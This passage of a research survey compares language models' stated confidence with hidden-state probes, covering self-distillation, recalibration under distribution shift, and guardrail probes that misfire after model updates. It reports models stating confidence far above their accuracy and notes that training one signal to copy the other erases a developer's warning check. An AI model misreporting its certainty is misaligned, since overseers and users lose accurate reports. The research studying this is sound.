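The probe's advantage is smaller than the paper's main measure suggests. That measure is a version of the Kuiper statistic that multiplies each error by the score itself, so the same error counts for less at a low score. For GPT-OSS 20B on JudgeBench, it is 0.060 for the probe and 0.128 for stated confidence, but their ECEs are almost the same, at 0.126 and 0.127. The probes also ranked verdicts little better than stated confidence did. For six of the seven judges, the two methods' AUROCs on JudgeBench were within 2.5 points of each other. Llama 8B's probe reached an AUROC of only 0.52, so it could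 barely tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

### Forecasts and factual questions

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* repeats the comparison on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to predict news events. The test had 302 questions with ten answers each. The prompt explained the Brier score and told the model to maximise its reward under it. Even so, the model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for the probe. Forecasts with a stated confidence of 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. Both scores had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the probe was better only in calibration.

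This probe averages products of the hidden state's numbers over the tokens of the prompt and reasoning, which captures how those numbers vary together. Another type, which learns which tokens to weight most, ranked forecasts about as well but was persistently overconfident, so reading hidden states does not guarantee calibration. The researchers also seem to have chosen their probe from 756 combinations of type, layer and position by its results on the test questions, which would make it look slightly better than it is. The probe's advantage was smaller on two sets of questions from other news sources, with ECEs of 0.064 against 0.089 for sport and 0.140 against 0.178 for Al Jazeera.

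The gap was much wider for two general-purpose models whose weights the researchers left unchanged. The table shows these results alongside those for Qwen3-14B from Xi and colleagues, whose trivia probe produced the 0.665 for York. They refitted the probe for MMLU but used the trivia version as it was on the other datasets.

| Model and questions | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
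|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash, forecasts | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, forecasts | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA (73% right) | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-14B, EntityQuestions (27%) | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen3-14B, NQ-open (44%) | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA (7%) | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-14B, MMLU (84%) | 0.085 | 0.030 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
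| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 (94%) | 0.045 | 0.398 | 0.64 | 0.86 |

Some of the forecasting models' ranking advantage may come from leaked answers. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafts its answer while reasoning, where the probe can read it. On the 423 answers that had a usable stated number and no such draft, the probe's lead in AUROC was 0.055, with a 95% interval that just includes zero. On GLM-4.5-Air, the probe kept a clear lead of 0.110 after a similar check.

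The model's stated confidence stays high whatever the questions, so its errors on the trivia datasets grow as accuracy falls. The probe's outputs fell along with accuracy on EntityQuestions, where it was as well calibrated as on its training dataset. Its result on SimpleQA is less impressive than its ECE suggests, because its Brier score there was 0.076, worse than the roughly 0.061 that a constant output at the base rate would have scored.

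The pattern on MATH-500 is the same as on RewardBench, but more extreme. The model was right 94% of the time, so its stated confidence, which is nearly always high, was nearly always justified. The trivia probe still ranked the answers much better than the stated confidence did, but its ECE was 0.398 because its scale was fitted on data where the model was right only 73% of the time.

### How a model arrives at its stated number

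The hidden states evidently contain information that the stated number doesn't convey well. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how the model produces that number, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. They considered whether the model works out its confidence only when the prompt asks for it, or computes something like confidence while processing its answer, stores it in the hidden states, and retrieves it later.

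The prompt contained the question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating confidence, and a final colon, after which the model wrote its rating. A language model's calculation at each token can't use later tokens, so any confidence signal at the line break can't be a response to the rating instructions.

The researchers computed the average difference between hidden states in high-confidence and low-confidence cases and added it at a chosen token. Adding it at the line break raised the model's rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the final colon also raised the rating, but the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35. Adding it at the token right after the line break had no effect.

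They then swapped hidden states between questions. When they replaced the line-break state of a high-confidence case with one from a low-confidence case, the rating fell, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. A swap between two high-confidence cases changed the rating much less. The state at the line break therefore probably does not merely encode the answer.

In a last test, the researchers blocked the final colon from using particular earlier tokens. Blocking access to the question and answer changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than blocking access to an irrelevant token. Blocking access to the line break changed about 21%, so the model retrieves at least part of its confidence from the line break instead of working it out again. But most ratings did not change, so other routes must exist, and the 21% came from a shortened prompt. With the original long prompt,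 blocking access to the line break had no effect, perhaps because the information also passed through the many tokens in between.

The stored signal is more than a summary of token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran and colleagues call the signal a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But the average token probability was slightly better than the stated confidence at separating Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

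Written reasoning may change a model's stated confidence very little. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* reports that when a 32-billion-parameter forecaster had to answer immediately, its average stated confidence on each question was almost the same as after full reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

None of this links the stored signal to the share of answers that are right. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, found that the hidden-state direction that tracks accuracy, $w$, is nearly orthogonal to the one that tracks stated confidence, $u$. Because $w^{\top}u \approx 0$, moving the hidden state along $u$ changes the stated confidence but barely changes the output of a probe that uses $w$.

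Orthogonal directions can still give related readings. Over many answers, the covariance of the two readings is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w^{\top}h,\ u^{\top}h) = w^{\top}\Sigma_h\,u$$

where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Suppose $w$ reads only the first number in the hidden state and $u$ reads only the second. If those two numbers tend to rise and fall together, so do the readings. Near-orthogonality is therefore compatible with stated confidence that ranks answers well above chance, as it does for most of the models here.

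Xi and colleagues favour a stronger reading, that a model's stated confidence reflects something other than the evidence for its answer. They cite Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer or abstain far better than it predicts whether the answer is right. The results for Eternis-Forecaster fit this reading less well, because its stated confidence ranked forecasts as well as the probe did and the problem was mostly one of scale.

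### Giving both numbers the same labels

Comparing a fitted probe with a raw stated number isn't quite fair, because the probe's developer has already used labels to set its scale. Radharapu and colleagues did not recalibrate the judges' stated numbers. A recalibration map corrects a wrong scale, and the probes ranked verdicts only slightly better, so a simple map might have removed most of the difference in calibration on familiar questions.

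Xi and colleagues ran the fairer comparison. They fitted maps for Qwen3-14B's stated confidence on the same 10,000 trivia questions they used for the probe, then applied both to new questions. The last column averages the results on EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA.

| Score | ECE, TriviaQA | Brier, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, raw | 0.178 | 0.184 | 0.825 | 0.542 |
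| Stated confidence, Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.131 | 0.825 | 0.294 |
| Stated confidence, isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.128 | 0.825 | 0.274 |
| Detector on surface features | 0.042 | 0.128 | 0.858 | 0.332 |
| Probe | 0.014 | 0.080 | 0.948 | 0.062 |

On TriviaQA, after isotonic regression, the model's own confidence was about as well calibrated as the probe. The probe still ranked answers better, so its Brier score remained much better. The result was the same for Ministral 3 8B, the other model in the study, with an ECE of 0.020 for the recalibrated confidence and 0.019 for the probe.

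On the other datasets, the corrected numbers were still far too high. The map was fitted to data on which the model was 73% accurate, but accuracy on these datasets averaged 26%. The way the model uses its confidence scale may have made this worse. Xi and colleagues sorted the TriviaQA questions into ten groups by average stated confidence. Confidence averaged 0.907 in the fourth group and 0.938 in the fifth, but the share of right answers rose from 55% to 89%. Any map that fits these groups has to be very steep, so a slight change in how the model states its confidence can produce a large error. The probe's averages for the two groups were 0.60 and 0.84, a gap much closer to the actual difference in accuracy.

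The surface-feature detector also used labels, yet it did worst of the corrected scores on new datasets. Labels alone therefore don't explain why the trivia probe transferred so well. The hidden states must contain information about unfamiliar factual questions that the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning do not.

Results were more even in mathematics. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, the researchers trained probes on problems from the MATH collection and tested them on 145 competition problems, with four attempts at each. For the ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe had an ECE of 0.083, compared with 0.270 for recalibrated token probabilities. They then trained a copy of the model with DCPO, which rewards correct reasoning and calibrated stated confidence separately. On that copy, stated confidence corrected by isotonic regression was better calibrated than the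 probe, with an ECE of 0.125 against 0.143. The paper gives the difference as 0.040, which doesn't match those two figures, but stated confidence did better either way. The probe still ranked answers better than any other score, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the next best.

### The wording of the request

The model's stated confidence also depends on how people ask for it, so a comparison that uses only one prompt can be misleading. Radharapu and colleagues found that judges gave better calibrated confidence when the prompt told them to reason about their uncertainty in words. Kumaran and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.12 when Gemma chose among named confidence classes, and 0.17 when it gave a digit from 0 to 9 after a much shorter prompt. They used a separate set of questions for the digits, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

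These effects are smaller than the largest gaps in the tables above. Better wording might cut an ECE of 0.17 by several points, but it is unlikely to bring the 0.661 on SimpleQA down to an acceptable level.

Wording can also stop the model from giving a usable number. Qwen3-14B wrote a valid score for only 72% of its NQ-open answers and 70% of its MATH-500 answers. Most of the invalid MATH-500 scores were inside formatting code that the researchers' program did not recognise. A probe doesn't rely on the model writing a number, and it scored every NQ-open answer. When Xi and colleagues compared the scores only on questions with enough valid numbers, the average ECE over the four factual datasets was 0.449 for stated confidence and 0.049 for the probe, so missing numbers don't explain the gap.

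### Training the model to state the probe's number

Few users can run a probe, because it needs the model's hidden states. Xi and colleagues therefore used the probe only during training, to teach the model to write a better-calibrated confidence score, a method they call *probe-guided self-distillation*.

They started with 15,000 trivia questions and sampled 20 answers to each from Qwen3-14B, at a high temperature for variety. A probe scored all 300,000 answers. A program then replaced the stated confidence in each answer with the probe's score, both in the final line and wherever the reasoning mentioned a confidence figure. In the York answer, the program changed 85 to 66 in both places and left the wrong answer unchanged.

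This can produce contradictions, such as "definitely true" next to a confidence of 35. The researchers therefore had another model, Gemma 4 31B, rate how well the wording fitted the new number, and kept one top-rated answer per question. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, on 10,000 of these answers, and gave the confidence tokens three times the normal weight in the loss. In a variant, they gave each answer the average probe score of all 20 answers to the same question.

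To find out which part of the procedure mattered, they trained other copies with different targets.

| Training target for the stated number | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.178 | 0.542 | 0.715 |
| The model's original numbers | 0.159 | 0.522 | 0.723 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.063 | 0.236 | 0.753 |
| Share of the 20 answers that are correct | 0.093 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
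| Correctness of each answer (ConfTuner) | 0.048 | 0.125 | 0.815 |
| Probe score of the answer | 0.024 | 0.113 | 0.783 |
| Average probe score for the question | 0.012 | 0.099 | 0.785 |
| *The probe itself, for comparison* | 0.014 | 0.062 | 0.795 |

Fine-tuning with the original numbers barely improved the model's stated confidence, so the improvement comes from the new numbers. The trained model's stated confidence is nearly as good as the probe on trivia and somewhat worse on the other datasets. Accuracy rose from 73% to 75% with both the new and the original numbers, which suggests that the gain came from starting with the base version.

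Surprisingly, the probe's scores made better targets than the actual share of correct answers, which is the quantity they estimate. The scores were also less accurate on a multiple-choice version of the experiment, where the typical error of the average probe score was 0.255, compared with 0.066 for the share correct in ten samples. Xi and colleagues think the probe's scores make better targets because they depend only on the hidden state, so a model with similar hidden states can learn to reproduce them for new questions. The actual share correct also reflects facts about each question that the hidden state doesn't encode, and the model can only memorise those.

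They tested this with two hybrids. One kept the probe's ranking of the training answers but used the success rates' values, and its ECE on the other datasets was 0.145. The other kept the success rates' ranking but used the probe's values, and its ECE was 0.233. The ranking therefore accounts for most of the benefit. About 92% of the gap in Brier score between the success-rate model and the hybrid with the probe's ranking came from questions that the models almost never got right. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, and they ran the test only on Qwen.

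A probe may not be necessary. ConfTuner, an existing method, trains the final confidence number directly on correctness with a version of the Brier score. It had the best AUROC on the other datasets and the best Brier score, 0.136 compared with 0.141 for the question-average variant. However, its final number sometimes contradicts the reasoning before it. For example, one response had "maybe around 60%" in its reasoning but ended with 20. Among responses that mentioned a confidence in the reasoning, 28% ended with a number more than 20 points away from it, compared with 0.1% after self-distillation.

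Reinforcement learning was less successful. Xi and colleagues rewarded the model for correct answers and for a good Brier score, but after 437 training steps its average stated confidence was still between 0.91 and 0.93. They tuned the method only lightly, so this is weak evidence against it.

### One signal where there were two

After self-distillation, a developer who also runs a probe no longer gets two separate estimates of confidence. Xi and colleagues correlated the trained models' stated confidence with the probe's scores for the original model, question by question. On TriviaQA, the correlation was 0.913 for the model trained on probe scores and 0.767 for the copy trained on the original model's stated confidence. Squaring these correlations gives the proportion of variation the two scores share, which is 83% for the first model and 59% for the second.

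The training removes large disagreements in particular between the model's stated confidence and the probe's score, which a developer with both numbers could have used as a warning. On a quarter of the TriviaQA questions, the original model's stated confidence exceeded the probe's score by at least 37 points, and the average gap was 57 points. After training, the average gap was 16 points. In the tenth of questions with the lowest stated confidence, the original model's confidence still averaged 0.675, while the probe's score averaged 0.191 and the actual share correct was 0.141. After training, the model states 66 for York and the probe outputs 0.665, but their agreement is no longer extra evidence because one number is a copy of the other.

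The trained model also learns the probe's errors. On repeated multiple-choice mistakes, which the probe scored at 0.67 on average, the trained model stated 0.69. A user who took the similar numbers as confirmation would be wrong on the questions where a second opinion would help most.

People who see only the text lose nothing, since they never had the probe's score and now get something close to it. People who could have used both signals do lose something, but the two were never fully independent. Radharapu and colleagues told their judges to write down any doubts before the verdict so that the probe could pick them up from the hidden states. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, when the researchers removed a news article from the prompt or added a misleading one, the probe's output and the forecaster's stated confidence moved in the same direction in 84% of cases, without any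 training to make them agree.

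## Does calibration survive a change of questions, error rate or model?

Calibration usually does not survive such a change, although the detector's ranking of answers often holds up much better. This happened with the judge probes on RewardBench and the trivia probe on MATH-500. A detector is calibrated only for a particular population of answers. *Distribution shift* is any difference between the data used to fit the detector and the data it is later used on. Some shifts have a known correction, but each correction depends on an assumption that may not hold for the new data.

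### Three kinds of shift

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the chance that an answer with given features is correct does not. For example, the earlier detector gives every answer about a person a score of 0.8, although 95% of the answers about well-known people are right and 65% of those about little-known people are. That score matches the overall share of right answers when half the questions are about little-known people. If 90% are, the share of right answers falls from 0.80 to $0.9 \times 0.65 + 0.1 \times 0.95 = 0.68$, so the score is 12 percentage points too high.

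In *label shift*, the base rate of errors changes, but right and wrong answers each look the same as before. For example, a developer might train a detector on a collection in which half of the answers are wrong, then run it on everyday traffic in which only 10% are.

In *conditional shift*, the chance that an answer is correct changes while the detector's input stays the same, so the same score no longer implies the same accuracy. Suppose a country elects a new president and the language model keeps naming the old one. The question, answer and hidden states are the same as before the election, so the detector gives the same score, even though the answer is now wrong.

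| Shift | What has to stay the same | Correction | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | Chance of being correct, given the features | Weight the old labelled answers to match the new mix | Unlabelled new answers, and old answers of every kind that now occurs |
| Label | Features of right answers, and features of wrong answers | Multiply the odds by a constant | The new base rate |
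| Conditional | Nothing | Refit the map or the detector | Labelled new answers |

Covariate shift does not always damage calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang prove an exact condition in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026). Let $Q$ again be the share of correct answers among those with the same features. Under covariate shift, a score $s$ keeps its meaning if and only if

$$E_{\text{old}}[\,Q \mid S = s\,] = E_{\text{new}}[\,Q \mid S = s\,]$$

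In the example, this average falls from 0.80 to 0.68. If both groups had been right 80% of the time, no change in the mix would have affected it. The danger therefore comes from grouping loss, the hidden differences in accuracy between answers with the same score. A detector with a large grouping loss can look perfectly calibrated until the mix changes. If it had no grouping loss, it would stay calibrated under every covariate shift in its features.

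### Correcting for a new base rate

The correction for label shift follows from Bayes' rule, written in odds. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. For an answer with features $x$, in a population with base rate $\pi$,

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid x)}{P(Y=0 \mid x)} = \frac{P(x \mid Y=1)}{P(x \mid Y=0)} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

The first fraction on the right compares how common these features are among right and wrong answers. Label shift leaves it unchanged, so only the last fraction moves, and dividing the new equation by the old one gives

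$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}/(1-\pi_{\text{new}})}{\pi_{\text{old}}/(1-\pi_{\text{old}})}$$

Suppose a detector was trained on data in which half the answers were wrong, and it assigns a new answer a 0.8 probability of being wrong. Then $p_{\text{old}}$, the probability that the answer is correct, is 0.2, and the odds of being correct are 0.25. If only 10% of the answers in use are wrong, the base rate of correct answers has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, and the corresponding odds from 1 to 9. The new odds are $0.25 \times 9 = 2.25$, which gives $p_{\text{new}} = 0.69$ and a corrected error probability of about 0.31.

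Counting answers gives the same result. Suppose the features appear in 40% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. In a training set of 500 wrong and 500 right answers, 200 wrong answers and 50 right ones have the features, so 80% of the answers with the features are wrong. In use, if 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, 40 wrong answers and 90 right ones have the features, so 31% of the answers with them are wrong.

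| Error probability from the detector (half of the training answers wrong) | Corrected error probability (10% wrong in use) |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.92 |

In log-odds, the correction adds the same number, $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, to every output. It is a Platt map with a slope of 1, so it doesn't change the ranking. Without it, a user who rejected every answer with a predicted error probability above 0.5 would reject many answers that are more likely right than wrong.

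Developers often change the error rate themselves when they build the training set. If a language model is right 90% of the time, they may discard right answers until half of the answers in the training set are wrong, so that the detector has enough errors to learn from. The detector's probabilities then reflect a 50% error rate instead of the model's actual 10%. Correcting them for the actual rate is well justified if the developer discarded answers at random, because the right answers that remain are still representative. The same correction may fail on harder questions, which can bring kinds of errors that were absent from the training data.

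The formula requires the new base rate, which normally takes labels to estimate. In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a method that estimates it without labels. The developer guesses a base rate, corrects all the new scores with it, takes the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing appreciably. The method assumes that the scores were calibrated on the old data and that the shift is label shift.

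### Reweighting the old answers

*Importance weighting* is the usual correction for covariate shift. The developer refits the recalibration map on the old labelled answers but multiplies each answer's loss by a weight,

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

which is how much more common that kind of input has become. In the example, answers about little-known people went from 50% to 90% of the total, so their weight is 1.8. The weight for well-known people is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Of 500 old answers about each group, 325 and 475 were right. The weighted count of right answers is $1.8 \times 325 + 0.2 \times 475 = 680$ out of 1,000, which is the new share of 0.68. With exact weights, the average weighted loss on the old data equals the average loss on the new data for any map, so fitting to one is as good as fitting to the other.

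Developers usually have to estimate the weights, typically by training another classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If the training data contains equal numbers of each and the classifier gives an input a 90% probability of being new, that input gets a weight of 0.9/0.1, or 9.

Dong and colleagues point out that the method becomes unstable when the weights are large. One measure of this is the *effective sample size*, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$. In the example, the 1,000 labelled answers are equivalent to about 610 equally weighted ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 had been about little-known people, each of those 10 would have a weight of 90, and the effective sample size would fall to about 12. If the old data contained no answers about little-known people, reweighting could not make up for their absence.

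### Why unlabelled answers are not enough

Both corrections can run without new labels only because they assume that a particular part of the relationship between features and correctness has stayed fixed. Afrin and Shihab prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) that some such assumption is unavoidable. Suppose the new answers all have the same features and a score of 0.5, and either 25% or 75% of them are right. Without labels, the data are identical in both cases, so there is no way to know whether the score should be raised or lowered. Any procedure must output the same number in both cases, and that number will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

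A few labels make it possible to measure accuracy on the new questions, and people often take a drop in accuracy as a sign that the probabilities have failed. The two are related, but only through the average score. Let $C$ be the share of correct answers at a given score $S$, $\pi$ the accuracy and $\mu$ the average score. The average of $C$ is $\pi$, and an average of absolute gaps can't be smaller than the absolute value of the average gap, so

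$$E\,\lvert C - S\rvert \;\ge\; \lvert \pi - \mu \rvert$$

If accuracy falls from 70% to 40% but the average score falls only from 0.70 to 0.65, the calibration error is at least 25 points. If the average score had also fallen to 0.40, the drop in accuracy would not in itself be a concern.

The probabilities can be wrong even when the gap between the average score and accuracy is zero. Suppose half of the answers score 0.25, half score 0.75, and both scores are calibrated on the old questions. On the new questions, 75% of the low-scoring answers are right, and only 25% of the high-scoring answers are. Accuracy and the average score are both still 0.5, but every score is off by 50 percentage points.

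### An audit of 1,176 transfers

Afrin and Shihab then tested how well recalibration maps transfer between real tasks. They used eight domains: mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge, reading comprehension, yes/no questions, summaries, code, common misconceptions and multi-step questions. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, answered 40 items in each. Judge models were given the question, a reference answer and the small model's answer, and wrote a score between 0 and 1 for the correctness of the small model's answer. These are stated scores from models that had the reference answer, so the results apply to probes only by analogy.

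For every ordered pair of domains, the researchers fitted maps on 24 labelled items from the source domain and tested them on 24 items from the target domain. They used labels from the other 16 target items to fit maps directly on the target. The main set consists of 448 transfers from eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The remaining 728 transfers came from four larger open models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a repeat of the main set with answers written by Llama-3.2-1B.

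The table gives the results for the main set.

| Map | Fitted on | Average Brier score | Transfers in which the map made the Brier score worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.414 | – |
| Platt | Source | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt, importance-weighted | Source, plus unlabelled target questions | 0.362 | 34% |
| Platt, then label-shift correction | Source, plus unlabelled target scores | 0.437 | 49% |
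| Isotonic | Source | 0.336 | 33% |
| Temperature | Source | 0.267 | 13% |
| Temperature | All seven other domains | 0.251 | 17% |
| Platt | 16 target labels | 0.278 | 12% |
| Temperature | 16 target labels | 0.243 | 9% |

The paper highlights that 9% of transfers are harmful with temperature scaling on 16 target labels, compared with 34% with Platt scaling on the source. That comparison changes both the labels and the type of map. With Platt scaling, using target labels cuts the share of harmful transfers from 34% to 12%. With temperature scaling, it cuts the share only from 13% to 9%, and the 95% intervals (2% to 26% and 0% to 24%) overlap almost completely. So a good part of the difference between 9% and 34% comes from using a temperature instead of a Platt map.

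Platt scaling probably transfers poorly because of its intercept, which matches the average score to the source's base rate. The fitted map then applies that base rate in a domain where it is wrong. In a fifth of the source fits, the slope also collapsed to almost zero, making the output nearly constant. Temperature scaling has no intercept and mostly pulls extreme scores towards 0.5, which is fairly safe in any domain if the raw scores are too extreme.

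The result is also modest. A constant output of 0.5 has a Brier score of exactly 0.25 on any set of answers. The best method in the table beats that by 0.007, and the raw scores were far worse than the constant. Sixteen labels stopped these judges' scores from being badly misleading but did not make them informative.

Neither correction from the previous sections helped. To see why, Afrin and Shihab built artificial shifts from the same judges' records, so they knew what had changed. When only the mix changed, in a way a Platt map couldn't account for, importance weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, matching the result with the exact weights. When only the base rate changed, the label-shift correction lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.214, or to 0.173 with the true base rates. When the meaning of the scores changed, no correction helped.

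Both methods therefore work when their assumptions hold, but those assumptions evidently failed on the real tasks. The classifier that estimates the weights separated the source questions from the target questions almost perfectly, because mathematics problems and dialogues to summarise share little vocabulary. Reweighting needs source questions that resemble the target questions, and there were almost none. After the researchers capped the largest weights, the 24 source items all counted about equally, so the result was ordinary Platt scaling. The label-shift correction gave a worse average Brier score than using no map at all, which suggests that errors in one domain did not resemble errors in another.

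The size of the accuracy gap was a poor predictor of how much Platt scaling would change the Brier score. The correlation was 0.25 in the main set, with an interval that includes zero, and 0.09 with the other model's answers. The raw Brier score on the 16 labelled target items was a more dependable predictor. Afrin and Shihab also turned the inequality above into a test that rejects a map only when its calibration error must exceed a chosen limit. The test needs many labels because it allows for the worst case in every estimate. In simulations with a limit of 10 points, it rejected only 13% of the maps that were over the limit when given 1,024 labels per domain.

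Calibration maps fitted on the source did more harm when the judge was better. Among the four larger open models, whose raw Brier score averaged 0.299, source-fitted Platt scaling made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started at 0.232, it raised the average Brier score by 0.052. Platt scaling on 16 target labels lowered that average by the same amount and made no transfer worse. This is one commercial model on 56 transfers, but the direction makes sense, because the wrong map can do more damage to scores that are already decent.

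Each transfer was tested on 24 items, so the individual results are very noisy, and the 1,176 transfers reuse the same 320 questions. Two of the eight domains also had rough automatic labels. Even so, the ranking of the methods was stable across ten ways of splitting the items and across both answering models. Those models are tiny by current standards, so the audit provides little evidence about how stronger models' errors would transfer.

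### Probes on new questions

Research on probes has found similar results. The feature comparison by Srey and colleagues showed that even ranking can get worse when the question format changes. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) note that studies of probes' robustness have reached conflicting conclusions under very different test conditions. Where researchers have measured both ranking and calibration, calibration has generally been weaker.

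Translation is a useful test because it can change a model's error rate while the questions stay the same. In *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing*, Paganelli, Civelli and colleagues (2026) translated 3,000 mathematics problems from English into nine languages. Before the model writes anything, their probes use its hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict how often it will solve the problem. Qwen3-4B solved 72% of the test problems in English, 53% in Turkish and 15% in Swahili. The table shows how three kinds of probe did on this model, averaged over the nine non-English languages.

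| Probe | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on English | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.213 |
| Trained on English, then Platt scaling on all ten languages | 0.729 | 0.099 | 0.208 |
| Trained on all ten languages, same number of examples | 0.741 | 0.043 | 0.190 |
| Trained separately on each language | 0.758 | 0.031 | 0.183 |

Applying the English probe to other languages lowered its AUROC by about 3 points but quadrupled its calibration error. A single Platt map removed little of the added error, because the same score corresponded to different success rates in different languages. Spreading the same 2,100 training prompts over ten languages worked much better. A developer who knows where people will use a detector is therefore better off including those cases in the training data than correcting the scores afterwards.

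A change of style can harm calibration as much as a change of language. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical statements written in several registers (levels of formality or technicality). The probes were good at ranking correct statements above incorrect ones, but their raw ECE averaged 0.341 over 16 combinations of model and register. Platt scaling lowered the average to 0.135. For one model, the cutoff that best separated correct from incorrect statements ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the register, so no single cutoff could have worked for all of them.

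The most extreme calibration failure comes from a probe on a video model. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) trained linear probes to detect whether the frames shown so far contain the evidence needed to answer a question. This target differs from correctness, and the labels come from timestamps in the video. They trained one probe on clips of which 68.8% contained the evidence and applied it unchanged to OVO-Bench, an outside benchmark where 13.1% did. Its AUROC was still 0.748, compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on OVO-Bench itself, but its ECE was 0.81. Its average output was 0.94, and 99% of the clips scored above 0.5.

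The drop in the base rate explains only part of this. The earlier correction would multiply the odds by 0.068, turning an output of 0.94 into roughly 0.5. The average corrected output could not be lower than that, so an error of nearly 40 points would remain. The scores themselves had also moved in the wrong direction, rising while the evidence became rarer.

Ben-Ami and colleagues used labels from eight videos to correct the cutoff by adding one constant to all the log-odds. Accuracy on OVO-Bench rose from 14% to 86%. Always answering "not ready" would have scored 87%, so the correction removed most of the errors but did not by itself make the detector's decisions useful. On five other collections, where half of the clips contained the evidence, correcting the cutoff with eight labelled videos reduced accuracy, because the original cutoff was already nearly right and using so few labels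 added noise. Developers need at least a rough idea of the new base rate to tell whether the cutoff needs correcting.

Ensembles may not prevent miscalibration on unfamiliar inputs either, even though they can in principle flag such inputs. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) used linear probes on 16 image models to classify satellite and aerial pictures, then covered the pictures with simulated cloud. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15% and the probes remained overconfident. Neither temperature scaling nor ensembles could offset this overconfidence. A more elaborate probe that models its own uncertainty roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud, but tripled it on clear pictures.

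### When developers update the language model

A new version of a language model computes different hidden states for the same text, so a probe's inputs change even if users' questions stay the same. A probe does not work on an unrelated model without adjustment. When Ben-Ami and colleagues applied one video model's probe to another with hidden states of the same length, the typical AUROC was 0.47, slightly below chance. With a rotation fitted by running both models on the same clips, the typical AUROC over all pairs of models was 0.71.

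Probes may transfer better between models trained from the same base. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a model that had learned to reason from text written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, yet AUROC changed by only −0.015 to +0.053. Tsatsos did not test calibration. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound harmful, which suggests that they rely partly on wording. Such a probe may survive an update more easily than one that has to detect whether an answer is right.

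A probe's scores can shift a lot even when it ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well as before. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, also studied probes for harmful prompts. They set each probe's cutoff so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with a later release. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. No probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.006.

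Raising every score by the same amount is enough to produce such a jump. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a cutoff that 1% of them exceed lies 2.3 standard deviations above their average. Raising all the scores by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the cutoff only 1.0 above the new average, and 15% now exceed it. If the harmful prompts' scores rise equally, the ranking doesn't change. In the real updates, the spread of the scores changed too. Shire and Kim had registered in advance, for 63 cases, the prediction that the new average and spread would together account for the change in the flagged share. In 90% of those cases they did, to within a factor of 1.5.

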